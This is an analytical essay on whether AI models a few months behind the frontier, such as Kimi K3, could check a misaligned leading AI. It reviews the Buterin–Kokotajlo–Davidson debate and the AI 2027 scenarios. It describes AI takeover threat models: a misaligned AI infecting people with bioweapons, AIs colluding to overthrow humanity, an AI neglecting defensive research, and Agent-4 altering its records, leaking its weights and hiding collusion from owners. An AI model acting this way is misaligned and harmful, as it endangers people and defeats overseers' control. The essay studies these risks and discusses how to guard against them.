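None of these estimates covers a Chinese laboratory, so the comparison has to rely on tests of the models. Kimi K3's best result was on KernelBench, where scaling01 placed it at the frontier together with Claude Fable 5. A kernel is a small program that runs one of a model's basic calculations on a chip. Researchers who try a new model design often begin with general-purpose code that leaves much of the chip idle, and a good kernel lets them run the same experiment faster. Writing kernels is real research work, and it is especially valuable to a company short of chips, because doubling a kernel's speed has the same effect on that calculation as doubling the number of chips.

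Kernel optimization also has limited room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues note that if kernels already use half of a chip's capacity, better ones can at most double performance. They expect AI to help most with improvements that take few resources to check, such as faster kernels, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test. If AI speeds up only part of the research, progress may accelerate only until the other parts hold it back.

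PostTrainBench is closer to a laboratory's main work. It gives an AI agent a base model and limited computing time, and scores how much the agent improves the model by further training. scaling01 included the result in K3's preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index but did not report it separately, so it is unclear whether K3 was nearer to the leaders at training models than at other tasks.

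The evidence on long software tasks is mixed. Moonshot's own results for K3 included ProgramBench and SWE-Marathon, which scaling01 takes seriously because of their scope and length. scaling01 judged K3's coding comparable to that of the US frontier. But the government tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro showed large gaps on PortBench and on long simulated attacks.

A lag in months can be roughly converted into a difference in task length. The length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every four months according to scaling01, and every seven months according to IFP. If K3's overall lag of five months also applied to software, the leaders could handle tasks 1.6 to 2.4 times as long as K3 can. That difference could matter a good deal for automation, because a researcher has to step in each time an agent goes wrong.

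### What would measure a multiplier

A test score measures how well a model does the tasks it is given, while a progress multiplier depends on the whole company using the model. The same model could produce a high multiplier in a laboratory with plenty of chips and a low one in a laboratory where experiments wait in a queue. A model can also double its score on tasks that were never holding research back. The multiplier does not rise in proportion to the score. Going from 80% to 90% on a benchmark may not speed up research at all, while a small gain in reliability may let a company leave agents running overnight.

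A direct measurement would be an experiment. Two equally good teams get the same chips and the same starting model, but only one may use AI in its research. After some months, each team shows how much less compute its new methods need to reach a fixed level of capability. If the team without AI has cut the requirement by a factor of 1.2 and the team with AI by a factor of 3, then

multiplier = ln 3 ÷ ln 1.2 ≈ 6

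No company is likely to stop a good team from using AI for months while its competitors keep advancing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest less disruptive alternatives. A company could randomly vary how much AI labour and experimental compute its teams get, or ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would show how much a shortage of compute limits progress. Companies could also publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

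Measuring the effect on a lead would also require the same figures from Moonshot or DeepSeek, along with a record of which AI the researchers were using, because a Chinese laboratory can use a released American model for its research whenever that model is better than its own.

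## Whether an AI a few months behind can check the leader

If the AIs behind the leading AI could protect people from it, they would still be a check on it, however large the gap in capability. According to Claim C, they could not. Vitalik Buterin disputed this in July 2025 in *My response to AI 2027*, where he leaves aside how soon superhuman AI will arrive and whether it is dangerous by default. He accepts almost everything in the race ending of *AI 2027* before the last step, in which the misaligned AI Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone, but argues that this step would be much harder than it appears in the story.

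### Buterin's argument

His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. In the race ending, the leading AI gains almost unlimited economic and destructive power in about three years, while everyone else's defences hardly improve.
2. This conflicts with the technology in the same story. By 2029 it has cures for cancer and ageing, and people can upload their minds to computers.
3. Other AIs could use technology of that kind for defence. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then.
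4. The defences don't have to win outright. An AI that already holds a powerful position has good reason not to attack if the attack might partly fail.
5. Defence is therefore unrealistic only where one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even roughly keeps up.

Buterin works through the third step for biological weapons. In the story, Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin estimates that better air in buildings could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling infected people at once by a factor of 3, and strengthening the immune system by a factor of 1.5, which multiply to 18. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. Dividing by 18 leaves between 0.7 and 1, and an outbreak shrinks when the number is below 1. Constant genetic monitoring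 of the environment would also make it hard to infect everyone unnoticed. He admits that these measures don't cover every weapon in the story, such as mosquito-sized drones.

He also lists three conditions his defences depend on. Some of the police and military forces that protect people must be outside Consensus-1's control. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack all of their systems at once, and unable to persuade everyone that defence is pointless. He expects software makers eventually to find their own bugs before release, which would make hacking harder, if good bug-finding AI is openly available. If only an attacker had such an AI, the attacker would have the advantage at first. He wants people to have their own AI adviser, only slightly weaker than the persuader, to help them resist persuasion. It might be enough if politicians, officials and some company staff had one.

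Buterin does not discuss DeepSeek or any Chinese AI model, so applying his argument to Chinese open-weight models is an inference. Nobody makes that inference in the LessWrong discussion of his essay, where DeepSeek comes up only in a footnote about the political tone of its answers. Kokotajlo comes closest when he writes there about the fictional DeepCent.

### Six months, three months and the cost of alignment

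In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay with his own comments. He agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular kind of attack, including a bioweapon, if a rival company had an aligned superintelligence, but he objects that no such rival would exist.

He thinks a lag of six months is probably too long. The stronger AI might find an attack the defenders had not thought of, or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several US companies stayed within three months of the frontier even while AI was rapidly improving itself. But at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expects that aligning one will set a company back by more than three months.

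This setback is often called an alignment tax. A company might have to restart a training run after finding a problem, or use a slower design whose reasoning people can read. In July 2026 Kokotajlo told the podcast behind 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that solving alignment would probably take more than a year. A cautious rival's lag is then

lag of the aligned AI = starting lag + rival's time on alignment − leader's time on alignment

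If the leader spends no time on alignment, the results are:

| Starting lag | If alignment takes 3 months | If alignment takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 12 months |
| 1 month, like the US rivals in the project's newer story | 4 months | 13 months |
| 3 months, the low end for Chinese models | 6 months | 15 months |
| 8 months, the high end for Chinese models | 11 months | 20 months |

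Kokotajlo expects alignment work to slow a rival by more than three months, so even one that starts level with the leader would miss his three-month threshold. By his figures, a close rival would not check the leader unless the leader also slowed down to work on alignment. Both thresholds are his intuitions, not results from a model, and either could be wrong by a factor of two. If the six-month threshold should be twelve, an aligned Chinese model eight months behind would no longer be too far back.

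Kokotajlo also expects the leading companies to buy, merge with or drive out their competitors during 2028. The slowdown ending includes such a merger, and he imagines one in the race ending too, though the story doesn't describe it. He also thinks Buterin underestimates what defence would require. Secure power grids and computer networks might save France from a sudden defeat, but France would also have to beat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

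He challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario and predicted that it would run into a timing problem. He thought nobody could build the AI advisers before 2028, and by then the leader's AI might be working against whoever was building them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone, made the related point in the same discussion that a technically possible defence may still arrive late. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

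### The time an attacker needs

Tom Davidson, replying to Kokotajlo, thought a six-month delay would be fine because building infrastructure across the physical world takes years, and so would an AI takeover.

The dates in *AI 2027* support his argument. OpenBrain has superintelligence by the end of 2027, and Consensus-1 attacks in mid-2030, about 30 months later. A rival six months behind would reach OpenBrain's 2027 level in mid-2028 and have two years to prepare. Even a rival 18 months behind would have a year. The leader would be far beyond that level by then, but installing air filters before the attack doesn't require an AI as capable as the leader's.

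So six months matters less for the building work than Kokotajlo suggests, but it matters more for the politics beforehand. The leader's AI could use its two and a half years to win over governments, remove competitors and discourage the projects that would stop it. Davidson's argument works well if an independent, aligned rival exists and people let it build, which Kokotajlo doubts.

They also disagreed about whether the leader's AI could quietly neglect defensive research. Davidson suggested asking an AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and having human experts write their own list. If the experts found a good idea that the AI had left out, that would be evidence that the AI was holding back, and developers could train it to stop. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could fund many impressive projects and leave out the few that would work. Some staff would become suspicious, he said,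 but too few to force a shutdown. He compared this to OpenAI, which he thinks neglects reforms that would limit its own power and faces no serious consequences for it. The researcher Lukas Finnveden objected that OpenAI would respond if the government and most of society pressed it. Kokotajlo conceded that a company united in distrusting its AI would be in a different position.

An AI from another company would make Davidson's test easier to run. It could produce a third list and would have less reason to protect the first AI's plans, unless the two were working together.

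### Whether misaligned AIs would side with each other

Finnveden thinks that if several AIs are superintelligent and none is aligned, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide what they gain. A commenter, GideonF, suggested that one of the AIs might do better by making a deal with people. It could ask for 80% of all future resources in return for helping to defeat two other AIs, rather than share with them.

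Davidson argued that a single AI that changes sides can expose all the others. People can also use courts and contracts to make promises they have an interest in keeping, whereas an AI plotting a coup has already shown that it breaks rules. Davidson compared the plotters to revolutionaries, who often turn on one another after they win.

The share people would have to offer an AI to reject a plot with other AIs depends on how much it values further gains. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that three AIs give their plot a 60% chance of success and would split everything equally, and that one of them thinks people would keep a promise 90% of the time. Assume failure and betrayal are worth nothing to it. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, the plot is worth 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.2 to it, and people must offer 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 22% of everything. If value grows with the square root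 of the amount, so that each further gain matters less, about 15% is enough. An easily satisfied AI would accept a tiny share, because it thinks people are more likely to keep their promise than the plot is to succeed. The example shows why Davidson emphasizes whether AIs would be content with modest resources.

Finnveden answered that AIs would probably find ways to communicate with one another, and that they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after a takeover. Once AIs passed some level of ability, he argued, people would be unable to tell which of two AIs accusing each other was telling the truth. He also thought people were unlikely to offer large shares credibly. Even assuming that generous offers would prevent a takeover, he put the chance that people would make them below 50%. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought that no such bargain would hold, because people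 could not enforce it against a superintelligence.

Davidson accepted that AIs might well become competent enough to make useful deals while people did not. But he thought some evidence of a plot could be simple enough for anyone to understand, such as an AI's attempt to copy its own weights out of the company. That seems right, and reporting such evidence is probably the most realistic way for a weaker AI to help. Even if it could never defeat the leader, it might notice the attempt and report it while people could still shut the leader down.

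### Similar training, similar failures

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski argued under Kokotajlo's post that Buterin's defences would all come from AI, and that in the race ending the best AIs belong to one coalition. Those AIs could fail to produce a crucial defence, or produce a poor one. Demski added that more companies would not necessarily help, because even hundreds or thousands of them would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data, and data from one AI had already made others behave like it.

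The table shows the chance that at least one AI is aligned in a hypothetical case where each has a 70% chance of being misaligned. In the middle column, there is a 50% chance that a single shared cause makes them all aligned or all misaligned.

| Number of AIs | Causes all separate | Shared cause half the time | Always a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 53% | 30% |
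| 10 | 97% | 64% | 30% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 65% | 30% |

Four laboratories are far safer than one if their failures have separate causes. If the failures share a cause half the time, going from ten laboratories to a thousand adds one percentage point, but the first few rivals are still worth having.

Demski's worry applies well to Chinese models, because several of their developers appear to have trained them on answers from US models. But The Decoder reported that Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that Kimi K3's results seemed impossible to explain by distillation alone. Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, also did its own reinforcement learning, during which a model could develop goals that the model it was distilled from never had.

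A student model that copies its teacher's habits might miss the teacher's faults, which would make it bad at checking the teacher. It is less clear whether the student would also collude with the teacher, since two AIs can make the same mistakes and still have different goals.

### A rival one month behind

The AI Futures Project explored a closer race in its January 2026 scenario, which Steven Veld wrote. Two US companies, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, are a month behind OpenBrain. Elaris at first refuses to let its AI reason in a form people cannot read, which slows it down. It later adopts unreadable reasoning with the help of NeuroMorph's research and ends up with a mostly aligned AI, Elara-3.

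When a leaked memo casts doubt on OpenBrain's Agent-4, the US government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is misaligned. Agent-4 has altered its own records and draws attention to everything suspicious about Elara-3, so the human experts find the results ambiguous. They still think Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and on that basis the president shuts it down and transfers most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris.

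But Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. DeepCent's AI, also misaligned, joins forces with that copy and hides this from its owners. Agent-4 then publishes its own weights and offers itself to dozens of governments as a way to avoid dependence on the United States. More than a dozen countries accept, including India and Brazil. The two misaligned AIs put their chance of taking over at only 10% and settle for a bargain that gives them three quarters of space and gives Elara-3 the rest on behalf of the United States and its allies.

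Elara-3 is therefore a partial check. It exposes the leader, wins the support of a government with a lot of compute, and keeps people alive. DeepCent, which was more than six months behind before the thefts, makes things worse. In his commentary, Veld says that aligned AIs have the advantages of truth and human support, while misaligned AIs can cause harm freely and act without asking permission.

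The story illustrates the argument over thresholds but cannot settle it, because its author decided which AI would be aligned. Veld is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo found the sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but took it seriously because similar things happen in the project's role-playing exercises. He also admitted that the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is flawed in that Agent-4 lets people shut it down without a fight.

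### Kimi K3 as the second AI

At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least 18 of them, which would cost about $540,000 at an assumed $30,000 each. A university, a hospital group or a city could afford that, but hardly any household could. Buterin's personal adviser would therefore have to be a much smaller model, and so further behind the leader, or run on somebody else's computers.

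Being able to run K3 also wouldn't be enough to match the leader. A government with 10,000 H100s could run several hundred copies, but OpenAI had about 170 times that much compute at the end of 2025. The defenders' AIs would be fewer and less capable, so the defenders would do best to concentrate on protecting a few vital systems.

Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Publishing the weights lets others run the model on their own computers. It also weakens Kokotajlo's argument about mergers, because buying a company, as OpenBrain could buy Elaris, would not remove the copies that people all over the world already have. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) points out that US regulators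 have no direct control over such a release either. However, if the leader stopped Moonshot from developing new models, a copy that was five months behind at release would be eleven months behind half a year later, unless someone with a lot of compute trained it further.

Openness also helps attackers. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, took open models' shrinking lag in hacking as a sign that the balance between attack and defence was about to change, in his newsletter *Import AI 465*. Attackers will soon be able to download abilities that US companies now sell with safeguards. A shorter lag gives defenders who can use the best US models less time to repair their systems. For defenders whom US companies don't serve, however, an open model may be the only capable bug-finder they can get. Buterin hopes that software makers will find the bugs first in the long run, but both of these effects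 come sooner.

It is harder to say whether a model like K3 is aligned. Kokotajlo assumes that DeepCent's AI is misaligned because the company raced as hard as OpenBrain. That is plausible for a future superintelligence, but present Chinese models may be too weak to hide long-term goals from their developers. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting companies use AIs for AI research only if those AIs finished training at least nine months earlier, partly to delay the point at which they could sabotage the work. By the same logic, a model some months behind the frontier might be a safer inspector than the newest one. A US laboratory has its own older models for this purpose. A Chinese model would add independence from the company under inspection, although distillation reduces that independence.

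The last obstacle is trust. Kokotajlo wrote that US leaders would not trust an adviser designed by DeepCent, "nor should they". With open weights, a US agency could run the model on its own machines, where Moonshot could neither watch nor change it, but any hidden goal in the weights would remain. How much this matters depends on the job. An engineer can test a program flaw that K3 reports without trusting K3. But if K3 reports that OpenBrain's AI is lying, there may be nothing to test, and even the American Elara-3 could not convince the experts in Veld's story. Governments that distrust Washington might accept a Chinese adviser more readily, and Agent-4 finds its hosts through the same distrust.

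So a model like K3 could do part of what Buterin wants. It could help find software flaws, look for new pathogens and give a second opinion, mainly for organisations with their own data centres. But it is unlikely to be the powerful ally that Kokotajlo thinks people would need once a misaligned superintelligence had a government's support.

### Agreement on a single hegemon

Kokotajlo criticises Buterin but agrees with some of his conclusions. Buterin worries about the assumption that the only way forward is to build one dominant AI, make sure it is aligned and have it win the race, because he fears this would leave no means of defence if the AI turned out to be misaligned. Kokotajlo wrote that he agreed, and that opposing open-source AI becomes riskier if Buterin's arguments are right. Davidson went further and saw Buterin's concern as a reason not to merge all AI development into one project.

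Kokotajlo and Buterin disagree about how to avoid a hegemon. Buterin wants to spread technology and make the world less vulnerable, which he compares to putting armour on the sheep rather than hunting all the wolves. Kokotajlo would also prefer that where possible, but notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He thinks it may be all right for weaker AIs to be misaligned, but never the strongest, so he wants countries to govern the development of advanced AI together.

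The project published its plan for this, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), in July 2026, a week before Moonshot announced K3. In the plan, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. At the end of July, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that companies should publish their research and let other companies and countries catch up. He called a monopoly or oligopoly on AI terrible. The plan relies on an agreement that holds the leaders back, rather than on followers keeping up during a race, to produce several comparable AIs. Independently trained AIs then monitor one another.

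On 5 August, in the project's clearest statement on Chinese models after K3, Lifland and colleagues put the US lead at about four to eight months. They estimated that China would need longer, about a year, to catch up if US companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from distilling US models and using US algorithms. They treat the lead as time that the United States could spend on safety, and don't treat Chinese models as a check on a US leader. As an example, they suppose that racing at full speed carries a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and that strict safety rules could reduce this to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China.

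Anthropic wants a longer lead over Chinese models and argues that stricter export controls and action against distillation could secure one of 12 to 24 months. It says this would also support talks with Chinese experts on AI safety. Such a lead could cover the year or more that Kokotajlo expects alignment to take, if the leader used the time for that. But it would also put every Chinese model well over six months behind, and he already doubts that a defender could cope with a six-month gap.
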